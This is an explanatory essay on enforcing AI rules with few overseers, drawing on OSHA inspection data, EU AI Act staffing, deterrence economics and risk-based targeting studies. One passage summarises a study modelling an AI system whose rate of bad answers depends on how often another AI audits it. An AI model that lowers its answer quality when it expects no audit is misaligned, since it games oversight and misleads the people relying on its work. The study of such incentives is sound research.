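# How a Few Overseers Can Hold Many AI Deployments to Account

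## How few people oversee how many AI systems

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking whether AI systems, and the firms behind them, follow the rules that apply to them. *Overseers* are the public inspectors, outside auditors, and reviewers employed by the firms themselves who do this work. An *inspectorate* is a public body that checks whether firms follow rules and can penalise them. Overseers usually check a *deployment*, meaning one use of an AI system in one setting, such as a hiring tool at a single employer or a coding agent at a single software company. The *provider* develops the model or system and the *deployer* puts it to use, so one provider's model can be used in a very large number of deployments. There are far fewer overseers than deployments, and inspectors in other fields have worked with the same kind of mismatch for decades.

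### The arithmetic of inspection

A much-quoted measure of the mismatch comes from American workplace safety. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces, though some states run their own agencies in its place. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, publishes a count of the inspectors every April. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) reports that the 2026 count found 1,651 inspectors (618 federal and 1,033 state) for 12 million workplaces. That is about 7,300 workplaces per inspector, and an inspector would have to visit 29 every working day to see them all within a year.

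The federation also calculated that federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each workplace under its jurisdiction once. A single division lies behind any figure of this kind:

years between visits = number of sites ÷ inspections per year

Inspecting every site in the federal share once in 191 years means about 5,200 inspections a year for every million sites. The *inspection probability* is the chance that an overseer examines a given firm or deployment in a given period. Here it is 1 in 191, or about 0.5% a year. If OSHA chose sites at random, a workplace that stayed open for thirty years would have about a one in seven chance of being inspected at least once.

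Gaulin describes a shift in OSHA inspections towards high-hazard sites, and an inspector who visits a laboratory has probably come because of an incident or a complaint. Choosing whom to inspect by predicted risk or predicted benefit, rather than at random or in rotation, is called *risk-based targeting*. Because OSHA targets inspections this way, the 191-year average fits few actual workplaces. A chemical plant probably waits much less time for an inspection, and a quiet office may never be inspected.

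The AFL-CIO campaigns for more inspectors and so has reason to pick a striking number, but official figures are also low. The Labor Department's watchdog counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO's lower figure of 618 probably comes from a later count and may use a different definition of an inspector. Inspections fell too. Sullivan and O'Brien's *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026) cites internal department data showing 20 percent fewer inspections over six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. If that drop lasted, the average time between inspections would grow by a quarter.

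Over the longer run, the interval has more than doubled, from 84 years in the first AFL-CIO report, in the early 1990s, to 186 for 2023, according to ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. Staff cuts explain only a small part of this. Gaulin puts the fall in federal inspectors since the early 1990s at 16 percent, which alone would have lengthened the interval from 84 years to 100. The rest has to come from more workplaces or fewer visits per inspector, and ASSP says OSHA's jurisdiction has doubled. For AI, the number of deployments looks harder to control than the number of inspectors, since a firm can set up a new deployment in an afternoon and an inspectorate needs months to hire and train one person.

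### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The nearest thing AI has to OSHA is the enforcement system of the European Union's AI Act. This law of 2024 bans some uses of AI, puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and sets transparency rules for others. It also regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Active enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three bodies share it, on the division of work set out in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

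| Body | What it enforces |
| --- | --- |
| AI Office, a part of the European Commission | The rules for general-purpose models; the rules for AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model; the rules for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines |
| National authorities of the 27 member states | The rules for other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The rules for AI systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies use |

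The AI Office therefore oversees a chatbot from the company that trained its model. A national authority oversees a hiring tool that a small software firm has built on somebody else's model, although the high-risk rules for such tools have been postponed until 2 December 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026).

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ a good deal:

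- Some time before August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported the reply).
- On 28 July 2026 Stan, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), gave 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates models.
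- At the end of July Politis reported 71 people in two units combined, the safety unit and the one for regulation and compliance.
- On 31 July McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Office was expanding by 38 people.
- On 6 October Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, passed on a *New York Times* figure of about 40 for the safety unit.

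The figures differ mostly because they count different things. The 140 covers the whole Office, which also writes guidance and promotes AI development. The 71 covers the two units at the centre of enforcement. The 36 and the 40 most likely both refer to the safety unit, counted at different times or in different ways.

The figure of 38 is harder to interpret. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, published by the Council of the European Union, gives the same number as an estimate of the extra full-time staff the Office would need for its new enforcement tasks. Another 15 people would move over from other work, for a total of 53. In July 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 posts for technologists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allowed, on one-year contracts that it could extend to six years (European Commission's *Job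 opportunities within the AI Office* (2026)). So in July the 38 were probably planned posts rather than staff already hired.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about 70 people in the enforcement units, about 40 of whom work on the safety of the most advanced models. If every advertised post is filled, the total will reach about 110 by the end of 2027. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office and the national authorities.

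The available comparison for Britain is of funding. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Calculating an interval like OSHA's would also require a count of AI systems, which is missing. The Commission's proposal referred to a "vast range" of systems coming under the Office and listed their number among the indicators to monitor. If each of the 71 people could examine ten systems a year and the Office were responsible for 100,000, both invented figures, examining every system once would take 141 years. With a million systems, it would take about 1,400. Authorities under the Act can monitor systems remotely and demand documents, data sets and source code, which may make an examination quicker than a factory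 visit, or much slower if somebody has to read all the material.

### The national authorities

The national half of the system is less far along. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the European Commission's list showed contact points for 8 of the 27 in March 2026. That list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting final adoption at home.

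The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, instead checks whether a state has designated both the authority that polices AI systems on the market and the one that approves outside assessors. By its count of 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both, twelve had got part of the way, and six had designated neither. Germany was among the twelve, but Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the country's Federal Network Agency took up the role on 29 July. That would bring the number of states that have designated both to ten, if nothing else has changed.

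Sources disagree about whether Denmark has a national supervisor. The institute cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that gives the main role to the Agency for Digital Government. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a B.T. newspaper report from 6 August, says the country still has none.

Designating an authority also doesn't add staff by itself. Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies, and Finland spread it over several more, including its energy and medicines regulators. All of these bodies already had other duties. The Commission conceded in August that enforcement would depend on whether states gave their authorities adequate resources.

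### Overseers inside companies

Public inspectors never see most of what AI systems produce. If anyone checks it, they usually work for the provider or the deployer. Providers employ reviewers to read conversations that software has flagged, for instance because a user seems to want help with a weapon. At a deployer, an engineer may read the code an AI agent has written before it goes into the product, and an office worker may have to approve an agent's next step, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

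An *alert* is a case that monitoring software passes to a person. How many violations reviewers find depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are violations. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rules, a reviewer who picks conversations at random will read 10,000 of them, on average, to find one violation.

The interval arithmetic also applies here, with days in place of years. Suppose a company's customer-service system holds 50,000 conversations a day and each reviewer can read 250. Reading them all would take 200 reviewers. Two reviewers could read one conversation in a hundred, or one in two hundred if traffic doubled.

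*Third-party auditors*, outside firms that check compliance, do some of the checking, often for a client that chose and pays them. The AI Act gives these firms a limited role, assessing some biometric systems before sale and AI in products that already needed an outside assessment.

The Act links public oversight to companies' own oversight through documentation. The provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for monitoring it once it is on the market, and must include that plan in the technical documentation that authorities can demand. A public inspector may therefore spend more time checking how well a company monitors its system than checking the system itself. Employees can also report concerns directly to the AI Office, which in August 2026 announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and other channels for complaints from the public and from firms that build on another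 company's model.

### Looking, finding, and what follows

The number of overseers mainly affects how often anyone examines a system. The *detection probability*, the chance that an examination finds an existing violation, is a separate quantity. What follows a finding is also separate, and can be a fine, an order to fix the problem, removal from the market, or nothing.

People often confuse how often inspections happen with how many of the violations they find. If OSHA inspects 1 in 191 workplaces each year and an inspection finds half of the violations present, a workplace with one violation has a 1 in 382 chance of discovery each year. Doubling the number of inspections would raise this to 1 in 191, and so would finding every violation with the same number of inspections.

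Overseers of AI systems can look often and still find little. Software that scans every conversation at a company may still miss most of what it is meant to catch. An inspector who reads a hiring tool's documentation may learn little about how the tool ranks older applicants. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office opened its enforcement on 24 August 2026 with formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. How much those requests reveal depends on what the Office asked for and how candidly the providers answer.

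Inspections can also change conduct beyond the violations they uncover. Suppose an inspector fines a sawmill for running a blade without a guard, and the mill keeps its guards on afterward. That is *specific deterrence*, the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it. If a furniture factory that no inspector has visited hears about the fine and fits guards too, that is *general deterrence*, the effect on firms that were not inspected. When inspectors visit about half a percent of sites a year, specific deterrence can affect few of them, so the inspectorate has to rely on general deterrence or find some substitute for visits.

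### Five views on what to do

Five broad views compete over how to use so few people, and some of them can be combined:

- Inspect rarely but punish heavily, so that even a small chance of discovery outweighs the gain from breaking the rules.
- Send inspectors where the predicted risk is highest, or where a visit is likely to do the most good.
- Leave routine checking to third-party auditors, and get firms to report their own violations.
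- Have software monitor everything, and keep people for the alerts.
- Hold the number and kind of deployments down to what people can actually check.

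## The case for rare inspections backed by large penalties

A large enough fine can make a firm obey a rule even when an inspector will probably never visit. The modern version of this idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from obeying it. Becker meant his theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery.

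### Becker's condition

A firm that breaks a rule pays the penalty F only if two things happen: an inspector visits (inspection probability p) and then finds the violation (detection probability d). On average, violating therefore costs the firm p × d × F. If complying costs c, a firm that cares only about its average profit complies when

c ≤ p × d × F

Becker himself used a single overall chance of conviction in place of p × d.

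Suppose a firm saves €2 million a year by skipping safety checks, the fine is €15 million, and inspectors detect the skipped checks half the time. Each inspection would then cost the firm an average of €7.5 million in fines, so the firm complies only if it expects an inspection in at least 2 ÷ 7.5, or about 27%, of years. If inspectors came once every 191 years, as OSHA's do on average, the fine would have to be €764 million to have the same effect.

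Becker thought it cheaper to raise the fine than the chance of conviction. He added up the harm that offences do to society and the expense of catching and punishing offenders. If a government halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same. As many firms break the rules and they do as much harm, but the government pays for fewer inspectors. The larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from the firm to the treasury, whereas a prison sentence requires guards and buildings. The cheapest policy therefore combines an enormous fine with a chance of conviction close to zero.

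That conclusion holds for offenders who are indifferent to risk or dislike it. Becker noticed that, according to judges and early statistical work on American felonies, offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, and the best chance of conviction to set for them is well above zero. Company managers may have a different attitude to risk.

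Most inspectorates can't choose how likely they are to catch a violation, because someone else sets their headcount. For that situation, Becker endorsed Jeremy Bentham's rule that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be.

Rare inspections may also work better on AI providers than on factories, because one fault can recur in every deployment of a model. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, showed that if each offence has a chance q of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If a fault is present in 1,000 deployments, and each has the 1 in 382 yearly chance of discovery from the earlier OSHA example, the chance of discovering it in at least one deployment within a year is about 93%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but inspectors may all miss a well-hidden fault for the same reason.

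### Maximum fines under AI laws

The main AI laws differ widely in the F they allow:

| Law | Violation | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models, high-risk systems or transparency | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |
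| New York's RAISE Act | Breach of a large developer's safety and reporting duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 53 | Breach of a large developer's safety and reporting duties | $1 million per violation |

In the first two rows, the European percentages exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. If skipping checks saved it €2 million a year and detection stayed at one half, an inspection every 75 years would be enough to deter it. But a company that large probably saves far more than €2 million by skipping checks. If the saving is 1% of turnover, it grows in proportion to the fine, and the company must expect an inspection in two years out of three to be deterred, whatever its size.

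Under the American laws, fines can be too small to deter violations at any inspection rate. A developer that saves $2 million a year by not complying and risks a $1 million fine comes out $1 million ahead even if an inspector visits every year and finds every violation. New York's $3 million penalty for later violations is also too small if inspections find only half of them, since the expected penalty is then at most $1.5 million. Prosecutors could raise the total by charging several violations at once.

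Fines are only part of what a violator stands to lose. In serious cases, the EU's AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A provider that earns €1 billion a year in Europe would lose about €83 million for each month off the market. But the Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, so a finding may not lead to a fine. If only one finding in four ended in a fine, the firm in the €15 million example would need more than one inspection a year.

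### Why F cannot rise without limit

A firm can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. For a start-up with €3 million in assets, a €15 million fine is in effect a €3 million fine. If inspectors came every year and detected half the violations, the expected penalty would be only €1.5 million, which is less than the €2 million saving. To protect small firms from ruinous fines, the AI Act also caps what national authorities can fine them at the lower of the two figures in the table. A company with a turnover of €5 million that breaks the rules for high-risk systems therefore risks at most €150,000. With the same inspection and detection rates, it would gain by skipping any check that cost more than €75,000.

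Stigler added that penalties have to rise with the offence. If the punishment for a minor assault is death, he argued, the attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. The AI Act's tiered fines follow this logic. If every violation carried the same €35 million fine, a firm that had already misled an authority would have little more to lose by running a banned system.

Courts can also block or reduce a large penalty. Becker conceded that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising F can lower the chance that anyone pays it. Under the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission sets for a provider of general-purpose models. If the firm in the example expects the court to halve its €15 million fine, the inspection rate needed doubles to 53%.

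Managers decide whether to skip the checks, but a corporate fine falls mainly on shareholders. A fine that makes skipping them unprofitable on average for the company may therefore still leave the manager better off doing so. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows in a model that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether it targets the company or the managers themselves.

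### The inspection game

Becker's condition assumes that the chance of inspection, like the chance of rain, doesn't depend on what people do. Tsebelis (1989) objected in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that police and inspectors respond to other people's behavior. He called ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint in the sand.

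His own example was a speeding driver and the police, but it carries over directly to a firm and an inspectorate that choose at the same time, neither seeing the other's choice. Keep the firm from before, which saves €2 million by violating and loses €7.5 million on average if an inspector comes. Suppose also that an inspection costs the inspectorate k = €50,000 and that catching a violation is worth B = €500,000 to it, in public credit or harm prevented. Since an inspection finds only half of violations, visiting a violator brings the inspectorate €250,000 on average, less the €50,000 cost. In millions of euros, the results are:

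| | Inspectorate inspects | Inspectorate stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm violates | Firm −7.5, inspectorate +0.2 | Firm 0, inspectorate 0 |
| Firm complies | Firm −2, inspectorate −0.05 | Firm −2, inspectorate 0 |

In every cell, one side would have done better by choosing differently. If inspectors always come, the firm complies, which makes the visits a waste. The inspectorate then stops them, the firm starts violating, and the inspectors come back. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

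Each side's probability has to leave the *other* side indifferent, or the other side would stop randomising. The firm is indifferent when the €2 million cost of complying equals the expected penalty, and the inspectorate is indifferent when the cost of a visit equals its expected reward. Writing v for the share of firms that violate,

p = c ÷ (d × F) = 2 ÷ 7.5 = 27%

v = k ÷ (d × B) = 50,000 ÷ 250,000 = 20%

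The fine appears only in the first line, so if a legislature doubles it to €30 million, the inspection rate falls from 27% to 13% and a fifth of firms still violate. Subsidising compliance doesn't reduce violations either, because c is also missing from the second line. The violation rate falls only when inspections get cheaper, detect violations more often, or bring the inspectorate a larger reward. For instance, halving the cost of a visit would halve the violation rate to 10%. Tsebelis (1990) later derived the result about penalties from four general axioms.

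The same game can arise inside an AI company. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, modelled one AI system that produces answers and another that decides whether to audit them. In their equilibrium, too, a heavier penalty for bad answers reduces auditing and leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged. Penalizing the auditor more for false alarms increases the rate of bad answers. A company that scolds its human reviewers for holding up good work might likewise end up with more bad work. Agarwal and colleagues proposed adjusting both systems' rewards throughout training, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52% in their experiments.

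### Replies to Tsebelis

Economists soon challenged the assumption that both sides move at once. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied in 1992 that the police can announce a policy first and stick to it (recounted in Franckx, 2002, *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*). An inspectorate that commits to inspecting 28% of firms every year makes compliance the better choice for all of them. Doubling the fine then lets it commit to only 14%, which restores Becker's saving.

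Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Governing AI Forgetting*. They modelled an authority that audits whether companies have removed people's data from trained models on request, and proved that disclosing the audit policy in advance is more cost-effective than not disclosing it.

The hard part is keeping the promise to inspect once every firm complies, because inspectors then find nothing and a finance ministry will ask why it pays for them. A legal duty to carry out a fixed number of inspections would help. Reporting the number of visits might help too. Stigler disliked this practice, and complained that the US Federal Trade Commission reported having inspected 12,625 fur and textile plants and settled 213 cases without any yardstick for how much enforcement was worth having. But an agency that gets its budget by counting visits has a reason to keep visiting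 compliant firms.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also pointed out that real choices come in degrees. A company decides how many safety tests to run, and an inspectorate decides how thoroughly to look. When choices are graded, fines affect violations even if neither side can commit in advance. Franckx examined an intermediate case, with several distinct levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in fines left violations as they were, as Tsebelis had said, but large changes could alter which levels firms chose between. A large enough fine for the worst conduct can therefore eliminate it and leave a milder violation in its place.

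Another weak point is the assumption that the inspectorate's reward doesn't depend on the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading for this kind of reason, above all for tax evasion. If the reward B rises in proportion to the fine F, because the inspectorate keeps the money or wins praise for record fines, doubling the fine halves both violations and inspections.

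Tsebelis's result therefore seems to apply best to an inspectorate that chooses its targets freely, gains nothing from larger fines, and oversees firms whose only choice is whether to comply. The AI Office fits the first condition fairly well but the third rather badly.

### Harrington's two groups

In some fields firms comply more than Becker's condition would predict. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and expected penalties were small next to the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time, as *Regulatory dealing* sums up the puzzle. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed how an inspectorate could get this result on purpose, by making the next inspection depend on the last:

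1. The inspectorate divides firms into a lightly watched group and a closely watched group, which gets more inspections and higher fines.
2. When inspectors catch a lightly watched firm violating, it pays a small fine and moves to the closely watched group.
3. When they find a closely watched firm complying, it has a chance of moving back. If they find it violating, it pays the large fine and stays.

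In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme on 114 Purdue University students. Players in the lightly watched group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the closely watched group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In the most informative version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars, and a closely watched player found complying in an inspection had a 90% chance of leaving that group.

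By Becker's condition, nobody in the closely watched group should pay 200 to comply, because the expected fine there is only 150. But complying can also get a player moved to a group where the expected fine for cheating is only 10 a round. With a 90% chance that each round is followed by another, a closely watched player who complies until moved and then cheats can expect total costs of about 877, compared with 1,500 for one who never complies.

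Players complied 63% of the time in the closely watched group and 11% of the time in the other, while the model predicts 100% and 0%. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the gap by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the more profitable option.

Even when it works perfectly, the scheme achieves only partial compliance. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. Firms in between comply only while inspectors watch them closely, and cheat while they are in good standing. With the experiment's numbers, a firm in the middle would comply about 31% of the time, at an average inspection rate of 29%. That is still better than spreading the same inspections evenly, because a 29% chance of a 300 fine is an expected fine of less than 90, too little to persuade a firm whose compliance cost is 200.

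Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that an inspectorate needs fewer inspections than under the earlier design if it moves firms into the closely watched group at random and releases them only when an inspection shows compliance. It then does not need to inspect the other group.

Mistaken findings are a problem for any scheme with a group that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that in one such design, every firm eventually ends up in that group if inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that threats against frequent violators also cost more to maintain, because the regulator has to keep carrying them out. In AI, a deployer that can relaunch its tool under a new company name would start again in the lightly watched group.

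### Kleiman's argument for concentration

Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, doubted that rare, heavy punishment works on real offenders. In *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), he granted that random, delayed severity would control crime if offenders were perfectly rational. But many are impulsive, short-sighted or badly informed, and he thought swift, predictable penalties would usually deter them better. A software team with a launch date next week may respond to penalties in a similar way.

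He also saw that each additional violator makes the others safer, because a fixed capacity to punish must cover more of them. The same firms under the same inspectorate can therefore settle into either widespread compliance or widespread violation.

Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of paying $15, for an average of $7.50. That is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. But if the authorities announce that they will punish Al when both violate, Al complies, because $10 is less than a certain $15. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too. The authorities get both to comply without hiring anyone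 or imposing a penalty. In principle, they can do the same with any number of people by announcing the order in which they will punish violators.

The strategy depends on the authorities knowing who has violated without having to check. In the example, they are limited in how many violators they can punish, whereas AI overseers are mostly limited in how much they can inspect. An inspector who visits Al and finds him complying has no visit left for Bob, who can then violate undetected. The argument therefore holds only if overseers can identify violators with little effort, such as through complaints or monitoring software, or if firms have some reason to keep complying after inspectors turn elsewhere.

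Start-up costs could be that reason. Suppose there are 100 firms, a €3 million fine, inspections that always find violations, and enough staff for ten inspections a year. Complying costs €2 million in the first year, for new tests and staff, and €300,000 a year after that. If the inspectorate spreads its ten inspections evenly, each firm faces a 10% chance of the fine, an expected loss of €300,000, and no firm will spend €2 million to avoid that. But if the inspectorate announces that it will concentrate on 15 named firms, each faces a 67% chance and complies. The next year, a 10% chance is enough to keep those 15 complying. That takes one or two inspections, and the other eight or nine can get about 13 more firms to comply. At ten inspections a year, about 56 firms comply after five years and 80 after ten.

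Kleiman stressed that offenders have to know about the threat, so the inspectorate would have to tell each firm when its turn came. It would also have to choose firms that will keep complying after the inspectors move on. A deployer that replaces its AI model every few months may have to pay for new tests each time. If each round costs close to €2 million, a 10% chance of inspection will no longer be enough to make the deployer comply, and the inspectors will have to keep watching it.

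## The case for sending inspectors where risk is highest

Kleiman's inspectorate could have started with any 15 of its 100 firms. Supporters of risk-based targeting think inspectors should choose more carefully, because a few firms often cause much of the harm. If a tenth of firms cause half the harm, a visit to one of them deals with, on average, five times as much harm as a visit to a firm picked at random.

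### Hampton, Sparrow and the OECD

In 2004 Britain's finance minister asked the businessman Philip Hampton how to lighten the burden of inspections without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, reviewed 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. He recommended that they inspect only when a risk assessment gave them a reason to.

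He found many inspections without one. The Environment Agency's inspectors visited a pet cemetery eight times a year. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law, made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises, reaching only 60% of them, and more than 71,000 inspections of low-risk premises. They could have reached the remaining high-risk premises with about 23,000 more inspections, by redirecting about a third of their low-risk inspections.

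Hampton wanted fewer inspections as well as better ones, and the two aims can conflict. The same officers checked 370,000 alcohol measures, 22% of the total, and found 2% inaccurate. They checked 18,600 traders' weights, 10% of the total, and found 6% inaccurate. Hampton calculated that checking 5% of the measures and 20% of the weights would save a quarter of a million inspections. But the officers would have found about 3,900 faults instead of 8,500. If they had done the same number of inspections but checked every weight first, they could have found about 15,000. Hampton didn't mind missing some bad alcohol measures, since most inaccurate ones favor the customer. A finance ministry can use a risk score to justify cutting inspections, while an inspectorate can use the same score to find more violations with the staff it has.

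Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulators at Harvard, thinks they should start with harms rather than firms. Sparrow (2012) argues that agencies find it easier to organize around established programs than around the problems they exist to solve. He told the Australia and New Zealand School of Government that real problems come in "awkward shapes and sizes" that fit no existing department. He wants agencies to study a harm the way epidemiologists study a pathogen, by finding the component it can't do without and attacking that.

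An AI inspectorate that followed Sparrow might target a single harm rather than rank deployments. If hiring tools were marking down older applicants, for example, it might trace the problem to a few underlying models and get the providers to fix them. This could reach thousands of employers without the inspectorate visiting any of them. Sparrow concedes that such projects are hard to close, and that an agency that keeps opening them can be overwhelmed by unfinished work.

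The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, accepts ranking risks by sector or type of activity as a useful first step. Where data exist, it wants inspectorates to assess individual risks objectively. It blames slow adoption on public pressure, cautious institutions, and an exaggerated view of how well the older methods work.

### How to build a risk score

Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford, built a typical score for water pollution. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes their method, which has four steps:

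1. Collect the results of past inspections, together with facts about each site such as its industry, location and inspection history.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts from those facts how likely a site is to fail.
3. Run the model on every site, including those that no inspector has visited.
4. Send inspectors to the sites with the highest scores, within the limits of the budget.

The US Clean Water Act covers more than 300,000 facilities, and inspectors reach fewer than 10% of them in a year. Hino and her colleagues predicted that inspectors could find seven times as many violations if they were free to go wherever the risk scores were highest. With realistic limits, such as a minimum chance of inspection for every facility and a fixed budget for each state, the prediction was that they could find only twice as many.

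No inspector acted on those predictions, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried a similar model in practice. E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* reports that inspections of sites chosen by the model found 82% more serious violators of hazardous-waste rules than inspections of sites chosen by EPA staff, at the same cost. The lab built the model, so it isn't neutral, but the EPA was persuaded enough to plan a national version. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance* reports that most environmental regulators have been slow to follow. An inspectorate considering a risk score should probably expect a gain closer to double than to sevenfold.

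These models predict how likely a site is to fail. An inspectorate may care more about how much harm a site will do, or about how much of that harm a visit would prevent. The difference matters in a case like this one, with invented numbers:

| | Injuries without an inspection | Injuries after an inspection | Injuries averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 15 | 11 | 4 |

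If the aim is fewer injuries, the inspector should go to the warehouse, which scores highest on expected improvement, even though the foundry scores highest on expected harm. An inspection would improve the foundry less, perhaps because its work is dangerous even when it follows every rule, or because its managers ignore inspectors.

Expected improvement is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same site both with and without an inspection. To estimate it, the inspectorate needs two groups of similar sites and has to choose by lottery which group to inspect. OSHA ran such a lottery for years, mainly because it was short of inspectors.

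### OSHA's lottery

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a program called Site-Specific Targeting. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the worst injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. Most of its 81 area offices couldn't visit every site on their lists, so each office entered the number it could manage and software picked that many at random. Workplaces learned they were on a list only when an inspector arrived.

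*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the sites picked in the lottery with those passed over. On average, each inspection averted 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep the worker away from work) over the next five years, a drop of 9%. An earlier study of random inspections in California had found a similar drop. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, some 35 times what it cost OSHA.

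They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have averted if OSHA had chosen differently from the same lists:

| Sites chosen for inspection | Injuries averted, relative to the actual program |
| --- | --- |
| Lottery among sites with high injury rates two years earlier (the actual program) | 1 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
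| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that the best of these rules would have protected up to 16,000 more workers from injury over the decade.

A rule simple enough to run in a spreadsheet achieved three-quarters of the possible gain. Four bad years suggest a real problem, since a single one is often bad luck, as Conversable Economist points out. Using injury counts instead of injury rates probably helped too, because it sends inspectors to large sites, where one visit protects more people.

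Ranking sites by the predicted reduction in injuries barely beat ranking them by predicted injuries. Johnson and colleagues found the reverse in a separate analysis of the 2007–2010 lists, reported in the study's online appendix. Choosing a site for inspection averted 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year among sites with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 among those with the largest predicted reductions. The margins of error are too wide to show which ranking is better. But the model that predicts injuries has the advantage that an inspectorate can check it against later injuries at uninspected sites, where it explained about 70% of the variation. No similar check is possible for a prediction of what a visit would have changed.

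The 9% figure may be too high. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In that analysis, each inspection averted only 0.8 injuries, a 4% drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

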